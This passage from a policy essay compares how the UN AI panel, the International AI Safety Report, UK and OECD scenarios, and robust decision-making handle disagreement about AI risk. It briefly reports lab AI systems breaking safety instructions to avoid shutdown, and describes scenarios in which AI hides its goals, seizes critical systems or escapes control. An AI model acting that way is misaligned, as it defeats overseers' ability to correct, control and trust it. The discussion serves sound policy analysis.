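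The panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It says that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. In the United Nations press release, Bengio went further, saying science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

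Both statements are true, but they do little to help a government choose between measures. People who put the risk at one in a million, 0.12% or 20% can all agree that there is no guarantee. In Lohn's terms, the panel has said that certainty against a catastrophe is incomplete, but not how much certainty there is on either side.

The panel also does not mention people who consider loss of control implausible, although every edition of the International AI Safety Report does. The panel says that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but does not say that such systems usually failed or got caught, which Bengio and colleagues had made clear five months earlier. Given the panel's mandate to record disagreement, this is a serious omission.

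### How the same panel describes the economy

The panel treats the economic effects of AI very differently. It says that forecasts "span an order of magnitude" and then sets them out.

| Source of the forecast | AI's effect |
|---|---|
| Conservative estimates | Less than 1% added to productivity over ten years |
| Intermediate estimates | 5–7% added to output over ten years |
| One scenario of full automation | Output rises about tenfold, and workers' share of income falls from about 60% towards zero |

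Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment can't explain. The panel explains that the forecasts differ because researchers make different assumptions about how fast businesses will adopt AI, how easily it can replace workers and what might hold it back. A finance minister can see how widely the forecasts vary and ask which assumptions fit her country.

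The panel then cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and superforecasters to "anchor" the range with a median of 1.2% a year by 2030. The main text of the United Nations report describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity in the United States, while a footnote describes it as total productivity growth. The footnote is more plausible, because if AI alone added 1.2% a year for ten years, productivity would end up almost 13% higher, well above the intermediate forecasts that the median is supposed to anchor. Someone who read only the main text could greatly overestimate what the economists expect from AI, even with the range printed next to the median.

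The panel could have printed the range of estimates from existing surveys about catastrophe, including the 2022 tournament and the AI Impacts survey, and warned readers how unreliable such numbers are. There are reasons to treat productivity differently, since economists have measured it for decades and will know by 2030 whether the productivity survey was right, whereas nobody has data on AI catastrophes. But the productivity survey also asked people to judge an unprecedented future, and some of them were superforecasters, so the panel evidently doesn't object to forecasts based on judgement.

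The panel's list of evidence gaps has the same imbalance. It covers seven areas in which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including productivity, jobs and the use of AI to make biological weapons, but not loss of control. The list gives only examples, but a reader could easily infer that scientists understand loss of control better than AI's effect on jobs.

### No scale of confidence

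Neither assessment has a graded confidence scale like the IPCC's, and both use words such as "likely" and "plausible" without attaching numbers to them.

Bengio recognised part of the problem in 2024, when he promised that the next edition would include more on how compelling individual studies are. Bengio and colleagues now describe the gaps in the evidence for each risk. They also distinguish risks with robust evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from those that researchers can study only through theory, modelling and laboratory tests. This resembles the half of the IPCC's procedure that rates evidence. They could easily add a rating for agreement, which would have to be "low" for loss of control.

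A scale would especially help someone reading both documents, because they are less independent than they look. Besides Bengio, at least four members of the UN panel have worked on or advised the International AI Safety Report. The UN report also cites the 2026 edition repeatedly, including for its account of the "evidence dilemma". When the two documents agree, a minister should count that as little more than one assessment, just as an analyst shouldn't multiply the odds given by experts who have read the same papers.

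### A guide to three views

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) is a guide that divides opinion about AI's future into three camps. The federation is a think tank founded by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs. It wrote the guide after workshops attended by more than 300 people, with money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

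| View | What its supporters expect | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage | AI will fall short of the hype | Premature use, fraud, wasted investment and distracted policymakers |
| Normal technology | AI will be powerful but manageable, like steam or electricity | Uneven adoption, fragile systems, too much trust in automation, and dangerous abilities in more hands |
| Autonomous power | AI may become increasingly autonomous or superhuman | Concentrated power and loss of control, possibly with existential consequences |

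According to the Federation of American Scientists, the camps disagree mainly over the pace and direction of AI development, and they draw on different historical comparisons, as the two groups in the 2023 experiment did. The federation warns against sorting the camps into optimists and pessimists, since each camp worries about something.

The guide gives policymakers five questions to ask about any proposal: who or what is acting, what evidence and comparisons the proposal relies on, which risk or opportunity it addresses, what evidence would count for or against that risk, and whether that evidence will arrive in time. The questions work well on Kokotajlo's request to limit the computing power that AI companies spend on AI research. The actor he worries about is AI itself, once it can do the research without people. Regular tests of whether AI agents can produce good research would show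 whether AI is getting closer to that point. The last question is the hardest, because the companies may already have automated the work by the time the tests are conclusive. A senator could use these questions to work out what she would have to believe to vote for the limit, though not how likely the danger is.

Unlike the two international assessments, the guide recommends policies, including better testing of AI models, incident reporting, independent review of high-risk uses, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease. The Federation of American Scientists chose measures it expects to remain useful across a range of possible futures. Many people in the "normal technology" camp could support most of these measures, but they would probably disagree with the "autonomous power" camp about restricting access to advanced models.

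### Whose views count, and how much

A consensus text can hide the range of opinion, as the UN report does on catastrophe. Forty people can all accept a sentence saying that no guarantee exists, but a sentence about how likely a catastrophe is would split them. The International AI Safety Report does better because it says that opinion "varies greatly". But that phrase would be true whether experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 10% or from one in a million to 99%, and the minister with a 5% threshold in the earlier example needs to know which.

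Bengio's best defence for leaving out the numbers is that they are unreliable, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Narayanan advised on all three editions of the report as a senior adviser, and Kapoor helped write the last two. But unreliable numbers can be evidence of how far apart experts are. The 2026 edition includes forecasts of AI capabilities, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, so its writers accept the same kind of evidence elsewhere.

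Listing experts' views separately can make a fringe position look as respectable as a common one. The International AI Safety Report says that "some experts" consider loss of control implausible and others do not, so a reader can't tell whether the split is even or a hundred to one. In the AI Impacts survey, at least half of the researchers asked about future AI advances put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more, so "implausible" was probably not the majority view among those who replied. The wording of such questions affects the answers, but a minister would still learn more from a rough survey count than from the word "some".

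The Federation of American Scientists describes the "mirage" view but relies mainly on the other two, which it considers more relevant to global risks. The evidence largely supports that choice. According to the United Nations report, the combined annual revenue of leading AI companies rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026, and the best score on a difficult mathematics test rose from 19% to 88% in little more than a year. Investors may still have paid too much for AI companies, but it has become much harder to argue that the technology itself doesn't work.

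The choice of chair and writers also affects what the report says. Bengio, who appoints the writers of the International AI Safety Report and decides on its final wording, is one of the best-known scientists warning about catastrophe. In 2024 Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the advisory panel, objected that the interim edition was "excessively negative" and could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which he feared would weaken its influence on policymakers. His is the only objection in an appendix called "Differing views". The later editions have no such appendix, which could mean that the panel came to agree or that members chose not to put their objections on record.

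The report's writers answer that they include people with very different opinions and that many outsiders check the drafts. The 2026 edition involved more than 100 experts, and its reviewers included AI companies such as OpenAI and Meta as well as civil society groups. The senior advisers range from Narayanan to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity. This answer is reasonable but partial, because advisers can be overruled and, as the disclaimer makes clear, don't necessarily agree with the text.

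The two assessments suggest that the choice of chair matters less than critics might think. Bengio has final authority over the International AI Safety Report, which includes the sceptics' view of loss of control. He also co-chairs the 40-member UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and its report omits that view. The panel may have left out the disagreement more because it was looking for wording that 40 people could accept than because of any one person's opinions.

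Clearer rules for dissent would therefore help more than a different chair. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford proposal for the panel, proposed notes of dissenting opinions and a separate advisory council that would approve the report and vote on changes to its wording, with a two-thirds majority required for each change. The notes would have shown readers what was in dispute. The council's votes would have given the report more political weight, but they would also have let a political majority rewrite a scientific finding. The UN panel avoided that danger by keeping full control of its text, and it could still add notes of dissent to its 2027 report.

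### What governments have done with the reports

Governments have given both assessments plenty of attention. Bengio presented the interim edition at the Seoul summit in 2024, the first full edition came out just before the Paris summit in 2025, and the 2026 edition was prepared for the summit in India. The UN panel's findings went to governments at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. On its *International AI Safety Report* page, the UK government asks advisory panel members to promote the findings in their own countries. The UK government (2025) also agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a permanent international home.

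These are signs of support for the reports, but they don't show that any government decided differently because of them. Such an effect would be hard to detect, because a report that makes no recommendations can't be clearly followed or ignored, and a minister who limits what AI systems may do in power stations could have got the idea from many other places.

The ban on recommendations is also hard to follow. The United Nations panel describes its work as "not policy-prescriptive", yet it writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", names the most urgent shift that governance requires, and calls a UN-based forum a promising place for governments and AI companies to talk. A government that disagrees with this advice now has a reason to question the science published with it. The federation's guide avoids this problem by openly presenting its recommendations as its own, so a reader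 can reject them and still use the five questions.

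## The British government's and the OECD's scenarios for 2030

A minister can also prepare for expert disagreement by asking how a policy would fare in several possible futures. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) and the OECD have each drawn up a set of scenarios for AI in 2030. Neither assigns probabilities to its scenarios, a choice that divided climate scientists in 2001.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

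GO-Science built its first set of scenarios quickly, for the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) starts from five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal and are very hard to predict. They are how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

GO-Science's June 2026 update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, explains how the team turned these five uncertainties into scenarios. They described two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty, which gave 32 combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and dropped combinations that seemed implausible or contradictory. Ruling out a single pair, such as very unsafe AI and very heavy use of it, would remove eight combinations. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

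The check for contradictions relies on judgements about which conditions can occur together, and experts dispute some of them. Someone might rule out the pair in the example, reasoning that nobody would rely on unsafe AI. That would exclude the scenario that many worried researchers fear most, in which companies and governments give control to systems they wrongly trust.

For the update, GO-Science added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5, and rewrote the scenarios around three paths for AI's capabilities.

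| Scenario | Capability score | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | Progress has slowed, people limit what AI may do, and most jobs survive. |
| Open Frontier | 1 | Progress has slowed, but cheap models that anyone can download have spread, and so have cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | AI can do most remote work, but people stay in charge, safety standards mostly hold and the economy booms. |
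| Transformation Economy | 3 | Equally capable AI has replaced a large share of office workers, and most of the profits go abroad. |
| Take-Off | 5 | AI surpasses experts at nearly all mental work, hides its goals and controls critical systems during an arms race. |

Each set's scores are relative to the time it was written. In the newer set, a capability score of 1 still means AI that is much better than the systems of mid-2026. Open Frontier's 2023 forerunner, "AI Wild West", scored 3 for capability, but comparing scores between the two sets would be misleading.

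Five scenarios also leave large gaps. Take-Off is the only one with a capability score above 3, and it has the lowest possible score for security, which covers both control of AI and protection against misuse. The 2023 set included a very capable AI with a safety score of 4, but GO-Science cut that score to 1 when it turned the scenario into Take-Off. Officials therefore can't use the five scenarios to test a policy against superhuman AI that is safe. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment expected a future close to this, but much later than 2030. A computer can test a policy against thousands of combinations and could include this one.

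### No likelihoods and no British policy

GO-Science chose not to assess how likely each scenario is, arguing that this kind of uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". That is too strong, since new data can show that a scenario has become impossible. GO-Science also makes judgements of likelihood in its key findings. It expects that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI, but in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at that level. GO-Science evidently considers Open Frontier less likely than some of the other scenarios, and it could have made this explicit with a rough ranking.

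The decision to leave out British policy is better justified, because if a scenario already included a British law on licensing AI, officials could not use it to see what difference the law would make. The same decision led GO-Science to leave out any largely favourable future in 2023, since most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action. The 2026 team added the Augmented Growth scenario to balance risks and opportunities.

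The Augmented Growth scenario breaks the rule, however, because in it the members of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have already agreed on international safety standards with other allies. An official deciding whether Britain should spend money negotiating such standards would be using a scenario that assumes the negotiations succeeded.

### One policy in five futures

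Under the instructions for a stress test, a team starts with its objective and asks what would make it easier or harder to achieve in each scenario, where the plan fails, and which changes would help in more than one future. The team also chooses signs to monitor and considers whether the policy itself would make some futures more likely.

The scheme in the earlier invented example requires AI companies to report accidents so that the government learns of dangerous failures in time to act.

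| Scenario | How the scheme fares | Useful change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | It works, though most reports concern small failures, such as AI agents deleting emails. | None needed |
| Open Frontier | It misses most accidents, because developers can't see what people do with downloaded models. | Make hospitals, banks and other users report as well |
| Augmented Growth | It works and fits in with the allies' standards. | Share reports with allies |
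| Transformation Economy | Two American companies hold most of the information, and Britain has little power over them. | Make reporting a condition of government contracts, and collect reports from users |
| Take-Off | It fails, because the AI conceals what it is doing and each accident looks isolated. | Test AI independently before it runs critical systems |

Reporting by users helps in two quite different futures, and Britain could require it now without anyone else's agreement, though sharing the reports with allies would need their cooperation. The team could also monitor how far downloadable models lag behind the best private ones, because reporting by users becomes more urgent if that gap shrinks. GO-Science puts the gap at about three months. The team should also check that the paperwork wouldn't drive out small developers, because that would push the market towards the two-company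 world of the Transformation Economy scenario.

The team has found a serious flaw in the scheme without agreeing on any probability, but it still can't decide how much to spend on Take-Off. A minister might pay for the independent tests if they cost £5 million, but if they cost £5 billion and are useful only in that scenario, she needs the threshold formula again, and with it a view of how likely Take-Off is.

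### How departments have used the British set

GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies, and 13 government bodies took part in workshops for the new set. It describes only one case in detail, that of the Department of Health and Social Care. The department assumed that AI would become highly capable and asked how well the health service could deploy, govern and benefit from it. It kept the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them beyond 2030, and examined their effects on patients, staff and fairness. The department then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to check whether the scenarios were credible and complete.

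The case study explains the department's method but doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. It is therefore evidence that officials find the scenarios usable, but not yet that the scenarios improve their decisions.

People who use a set of scenarios without probabilities can end up assigning them implicitly. By dropping both slow scenarios, the department in effect treated slow progress as too unlikely to plan for. It may have been right about AI's capabilities, but Open Frontier, one of the two it dropped, is also the scenario with frequent AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals and hostile states. Hospitals are an obvious target, so a health department would do well to test its plans against those attacks even if it expects AI to progress faster.

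### The OECD's four paths

The OECD's scenarios cover only what AI will be able to do, not jobs, security or relations between countries. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, using information available up to October 2025. It scores AI on nine abilities, from language to handling objects, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on each ability.

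For each path, they also projected the longest software tasks AI could complete at least half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert.

| Path | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Comparison from history |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | 2 days | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
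| Progress continues | 24 days | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | More than a month | DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster after 2000 |

The "days" are 24 hours of working time, so a two-day task would take a person more than a week at the office.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four paths. But they report that the experts they consulted expected AI in 2030 to be at about the level of the "slows" or "continues" paths. This is useful information about likelihood that the four headings don't show.

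Agreement between the two sets of scenarios shouldn't reassure anyone much, because they weren't produced independently. GO-Science lists Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, among its outside advisers, and some of GO-Science's descriptions of AI's abilities closely match the OECD's. The OECD team also interviewed Bengio and consulted writers of the International AI Safety Report.

### Which paths events have overtaken

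The OECD's "stalls" path was out of date for software almost as soon as the paper appeared in February 2026. GO-Science cites METR's estimate that by that month AI could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, three times the length that "stalls" allows for 2030. Hobbs and colleagues started their projections from 137-minute tasks, although their annex reports that GPT-5 could already complete 217-minute tasks.

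The estimate was also well ahead of the "continues" path, which has AI reaching 24-day tasks by mid-2030. Those tasks are 48 times as long as 12-hour ones, a difference of about five and a half doublings. At the path's pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach 12-hour tasks about 39 months before mid-2030, in the spring of 2027, which is more than a year later than it did.

"Slows" allows tasks of about 48 hours by mid-2030, only four times the February figure of 12 hours. At the UN panel's doubling time of four to seven months, the February figure would grow to between 32 and 68 hours by December. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that AI has already made most or all of the progress that "slows" allows by mid-2030, three and a half years from now.

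Progress in mathematics supports the same conclusion. Hobbs and colleagues reported that AI could solve 20% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test that mathematicians designed to require insight. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the test's hardest tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

The "stalls" scenario is therefore untenable, and "slows" is no longer a sensible planning assumption for software or mathematics. "Slows" could still be right about robots, which in that scenario work mostly in controlled places such as warehouses. "Continues" and "accelerates" both remain possible, because early progress on software doesn't show whether AI will match people at everything else by 2030.

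The British slow path, Slow Burn, is harder to judge because GO-Science doesn't specify how reliably AI completes tasks in it. Progress slows only after 2028, and AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that would take an experienced person "days". If METR's 12 hours doubled every seven months until the end of 2028, it would reach about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. This seems to contradict the scenario, but METR's figure is for tasks that AI completes half the time, and the tasks it can complete more reliably are much shorter. GPT-5 could manage 217-minute tasks at a 50% success rate but only 26-minute tasks at 80%. Depending on the success rate GO-Science had in mind, "days" might mean tasks that AI can already do or tasks it won't be able to do for two years.

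Both scenarios in the British government's slow path describe the AI of 2030 as limited at producing new insights, but this is already untrue in mathematics.

### Who retires a scenario?

GO-Science does replace scenarios. It dropped the name "AI Disappoints" because AI now seems unlikely to disappoint conclusively, and it merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into "Take-Off". But the second set came two and a half years after the first. In February 2024, soon after GO-Science finished the first set, the best AI could complete software tasks of only a few minutes. The first set became public in April 2025, when much of the time between the two sets had already passed.

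Between editions, GO-Science lets the teams using the scenarios decide what to monitor. A transport team could therefore abandon a scenario while a defence team continued to plan for it, although the scenarios are supposed to give the whole government a common baseline. Evidence against the scenarios as a set is also hard to find, because GO-Science expects the real future to combine parts of several of them, and almost any event will match some part of one.

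It would be better to publish each scenario with a test for when to drop it, and to name the office that will apply the test every six months. The "stalls" scenario, for example, might be dropped if two independent evaluators find that AI can complete eight-hour software tasks at a stated success rate. The designers of the IPCC's scenarios set a useful precedent in 2026 when they declared their highest pathway implausible and published their reasons.

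Whoever applies the test should drop only the part of a scenario that has failed. In Slow Burn, businesses also adopt AI cautiously, because of legal liability, public opposition and the difficulty of reorganising work. They could do so even if AI becomes extremely capable, which is roughly what Kapoor and colleagues expect. GO-Science acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption, but all three of its more capable scenarios score 4 or 5 for adoption.

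### How much do capability paths explain?

This gap matters because differences in AI's capabilities may explain surprisingly little of what a finance ministry wants to know. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants forecast American economic growth overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and gave a probability for each scenario. On average, the economists gave slow progress 39%, moderate 47% and rapid 14%.

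The median economist expected growth in the five years to 2030 to average 2.0% a year if AI progress was slow and 3.3% if it was rapid, a difference of only 1.3 percentage points. Within the rapid scenario alone, the median economist saw a one in ten chance of growth below 1.2% and a one in ten chance of growth above 5.5%. Most of the uncertainty about growth would therefore remain even if the speed of AI progress were known.

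Karger and colleagues measured this by dividing up the variance, a standard measure of how widely possible outcomes are spread. The method uses a rule from probability theory:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

A hypothetical example with numbers close to theirs shows how the second term works. If rapid progress had a 14% chance and raised expected growth by one percentage point compared with slow or moderate progress, the variance between scenarios would be 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12. That would be about 5% of the total variance in the economists' forecasts, which was 2.23.

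Karger and colleagues then split each term again, to separate each economist's own uncertainty from disagreement between economists.

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% |
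| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% |

The last two rows add up to about 5%. If an economist knew in advance which scenario would happen, the typical spread (standard deviation) of her forecast would shrink by less than 3%.

Comparing the 16.1% with the 0.3% suggests that the economists disagree far more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will progress. In their written reasons, they cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars.

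The economists' probability for rapid progress, which looks too low given recent advances, only partly explains the scenarios' low share. In the invented calculation, raising that probability to 50% without changing the spread within each scenario would increase the scenarios' share only to about 8%.

Some of the study's apparent disagreement about economics may really be about AI, because two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different technology. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because participants' written reasons suggest they understood the scenarios in similar ways. They also acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

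If the result is broadly right, a finance ministry would learn little from scenarios that vary only AI's capabilities, as the OECD's do. The British set is better suited to the problem because two of its scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have the same capability score but different economic outcomes. One brings a boom with stable unemployment, and the other brings weak growth and recession-level unemployment. But the set has only one scenario for the fastest progress, where the economists were most uncertain. Their forecasts for rapid progress had a standard deviation of 1.98 percentage points, compared with 1.36 for slow and moderate progress combined. GO-Science could fill two of the set's gaps by adding a second fast scenario in which AI is safe but businesses adopt it slowly.

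### Why the result may not apply to catastrophe

Economic growth varies every year for reasons unrelated to AI, such as recessions and oil prices. Much of each economist's uncertainty within a scenario presumably comes from this variation. Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe don't include such variation, so the speed of AI progress could matter much more to them.

The survey also wasn't designed to measure how likely people thought a disaster was. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and fitted a bell curve to each person's answers about growth. An economist who saw a 1% chance that AI would destroy the economy could have given the same three numbers as one who saw no chance. When they plotted the combined forecasts, they put everything below zero, from a mild recession to the end of civilisation, in one category.

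Share of variance is a poor guide to how much scenarios matter for rare events in any case. The LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and the 2% applies otherwise, the overall risk is 3.1%. The total variance for this yes-or-no event is 0.031 × 0.969 = 0.030, and the variance between scenarios is 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.08² = 0.0008. The scenarios therefore account for only about 2.5% of the variance, even less than they did for growth. Yet the risk is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, and a measure justified only when the risk exceeds 5% would be justified only in the rapid scenario.

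The finding about disagreement is more likely to apply to scenarios for catastrophe, because the two groups in the 2023 experiment also disagreed less about whether powerful AI would arrive than about what would follow. Those scenarios would therefore have to include several versions of the same highly capable AI, some safe and some not, and societies that respond well or badly.

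## Robust decision-making, from river planning to AI policy

Robust decision-making uses computers to test each policy against hundreds, thousands or even millions of futures, instead of a handful of scenarios such as the British government's five or the OECD's four. Analysts look for a policy that does acceptably well in most of those futures, rather than the best policy for the future they expect.

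### Looking for the futures in which a policy fails

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, set out the method for RAND, an American research organisation. They describe essays from 1893 in which 74 commentators predicted American life in the 1990s. One writer expected businesses to communicate by electric transmission, and another thought three hours would count as a long day's work. Nobody in 1893 could have known which predictions to believe, so a government acting on them would have needed a policy that didn't depend on picking the right one.

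The method has four steps, which analysts repeat as often as they need to:

1. List the options, the uncertain factors that the government can't control, the ways these might interact, and the standards by which different groups would judge the results.
2. Run each option over a large number of futures.
3. Search for futures in which a promising option does badly, and find out what they have in common.
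4. Change the option or add a new one to deal with those failures, then test again.

Lempert and colleagues compare options by their regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future would have done:

regret = result of the best option in that future − result of the chosen option in that future

A robust option has a small regret across a wide range of futures, even when people with different values judge the results.

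To demonstrate the method, Lempert and colleagues used a simple computer model of economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. Every fixed policy they tried did badly in some futures. They settled on a policy that sets ten-year targets for pollution, adjusts each year to meet them, and relaxes them if the cost gets too high. Other researchers at RAND then invented surprises to try to make it fail. Lempert and colleagues made no policy recommendations, because the model was too simple and the only "stakeholders" were the RAND researchers.

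The method can use probabilities, but Lempert and colleagues find them most useful late in the analysis, when only a few uncertainties still affect the decision. An official can then ask which probabilities would change the decision, which is often easier to answer than what the probabilities are.

### The Colorado River study of 2012

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million Americans in seven states. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012), conducted with those states, covered the period through 2060. Analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs to produce 23,508 futures. The flows came from a century of records, a reconstruction of nearly 1,250 years, a blend of the two, and 112 climate-model projections.

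One sign of failure was Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level. This tended to happen when the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land with a foot of water.) Managers can compare the real river with those conditions even if they disagree about how likely the conditions are. From 2000 to 2018, the flow averaged only about 12.4 million acre-feet a year.

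The public and other interested groups suggested more than 150 remedies, including towing icebergs to California. The analysts reduced these to about 30 representative options and built four packages from them. In the simulations, each package adopted its options only when river conditions warranted them. The table shows the share of simulated years from 2041 to 2060 in which Lake Mead was too low.

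| Package | Contents | All four sources of flows | Climate-model flows only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No new measures | 19% | 44% |
| A | Everything in B or C | 3% | 11% |
| B | Proven technology with a reliable long-term yield | 3% | 11% |
| C | Options that use little energy and do less environmental harm | 5% | 17% |
| D | Only the options in both B and C | 6% | 18% |

The Bureau of Reclamation and the states did not choose a package. They wanted to show several ways to deal with a shortage, each with its own costs. But the results suggest where people with different priorities could start. Package D contains only the options common to B and C, yet it achieves 13 of A's 16 percentage points of improvement. All four packages save a million acre-feet a year in cities and another million on farms. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom,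 2012) also lists conservation in cities and on farms among the options that consistently helped.

The study avoided stating probabilities, but its headline figure of 19% depends on them. That figure is the average of the results for the four sources of flows (7%, 9%, 16% and 44%), so it gives the climate models a weight of one quarter. The figure would be 44% with the climate models alone. It would be about 13% if every flow sequence counted equally, because the climate models supplied only 112 of the 1,959 sequences.

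Even the 23,508 futures left out an important possibility, that the total area of irrigated farmland would grow. It shrank in all six projections of demand, and the Bureau of Reclamation acknowledged that some plausible futures should have included growth.

### The river after 2026

The Bureau of Reclamation used related methods again to prepare for the expiry of the river's operating rules in 2026. In a draft plan published that January, it expected the river to become drier but found no scientific consensus on how likely any given flow was. The draft covered 1,200 futures, according to *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators* (McNeece, 2026).

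The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that analysts checked how widely each plan met its goals across the range of flows, and which flows were likely to make it fail. The draft's summary, the Bureau's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), warns that in the driest futures even unprecedented cuts in water use might not stabilise the reservoirs. Analysts relying on a forecast of average flow could easily have missed that danger. In comments published by Audubon (2026), a coalition of conservation groups welcomed the draft because it was no longer based on the assumption that the river would soon recover.

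The states still could not agree. Cohen (2026), in *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*, describes reactions in July to the final version of the federal plan, after years of stalled negotiations. Winslow (2026), in *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*, reports that the federal government adopted its own plan in August. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) describes a broad ten-year framework with operating guidelines for only the first two years.

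The method let the planners proceed without agreeing on probabilities, but it couldn't make a state accept less water. The 2012 study listed proposals for changing how the states share and manage the river but didn't assess them, because many raised legal and political questions. The method also wouldn't settle a disagreement between governments about who should bear the cost of AI safety, even if they accepted every simulation.

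### Plans that change when the measurements do

An adaptive plan specifies which steps to take now, which to prepare for later, and which measurements will trigger the later ones. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) describes such a plan for London's flood defences. Approved in 2012, it is meant to protect 1.25 million people and £200 billion of property until the end of the century. It assumes that the sea will rise by 90 centimetres by 2100, but engineers can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The government therefore did not have to settle the scientific dispute about Antarctica's ice before starting work, or pay immediately for defences against the worst case.

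The plan has ten indicators of change, such as sea level and the condition of the defences. Officials review the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten (Environment Agency, *Taking an adaptive approach*). The ten-year review found that sea level rise had accelerated and that climate change was wearing out the defences faster (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*). In its 2023 update, the agency brought forward the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also brought forward the decision on how to replace the barrier, from 2050 to 2040, and kept all the options open (Environment Agency, *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*).

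This is good evidence that a government can revise such a plan when the facts change. It's too early to know whether the big steps will come in time. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project* acknowledges that upgrading the defences will take significantly longer than planners had thought.

A delay like that changes when the work has to start. If the danger grows at a steady rate, then

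trigger level = dangerous level − (yearly rise × years needed to respond)

Suppose a sea wall must be raised before the sea has risen 50 centimetres, the sea rises one centimetre a year, and building takes 20 years. Work must start by the time the sea has risen 30 centimetres. If building takes 30 years, work must start at 20 centimetres, and if the sea also rises faster, at 1.5 centimetres a year, it must start at 5.

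### Three options for a risk of unknown size

An invented example shows how these ideas could help a minister with AI. A catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and she has three options. Doing nothing costs nothing. A moderate measure costs 2 and removes 30% of the risk, and a strong measure costs 50 and removes 80%. If p is the probability of catastrophe without any measure, the expected totals, counting both the cost of the measure and the remaining loss, are:

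- Nothing: 1,000p
- Moderate: 2 + 700p
- Strong: 50 + 200p

The moderate measure is better than doing nothing when 300p is more than 2, which means p is above 0.67%. The strong measure is better than the moderate one when 500p is more than 48, which means p is above 9.6%. The best choice changes only at these two points.

The five experts from the section on pooling put the risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, but the five estimates lead to only three choices. The first two experts would do nothing, the third would take the moderate measure and the last two would take the strong one. The minister can ignore the difference between 10% and 40%, because the choice is the same at both, but not the difference between 9% and 10%, because at 9% the choice would be the moderate measure.

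She still has to choose between the bands, and pooling the estimates doesn't settle the choice because the result depends on how she pools them. She would choose the strong measure if she used the panel's mean of 10.5%, but the moderate one if she used its median of 2%.

### Whose estimate sets the regret

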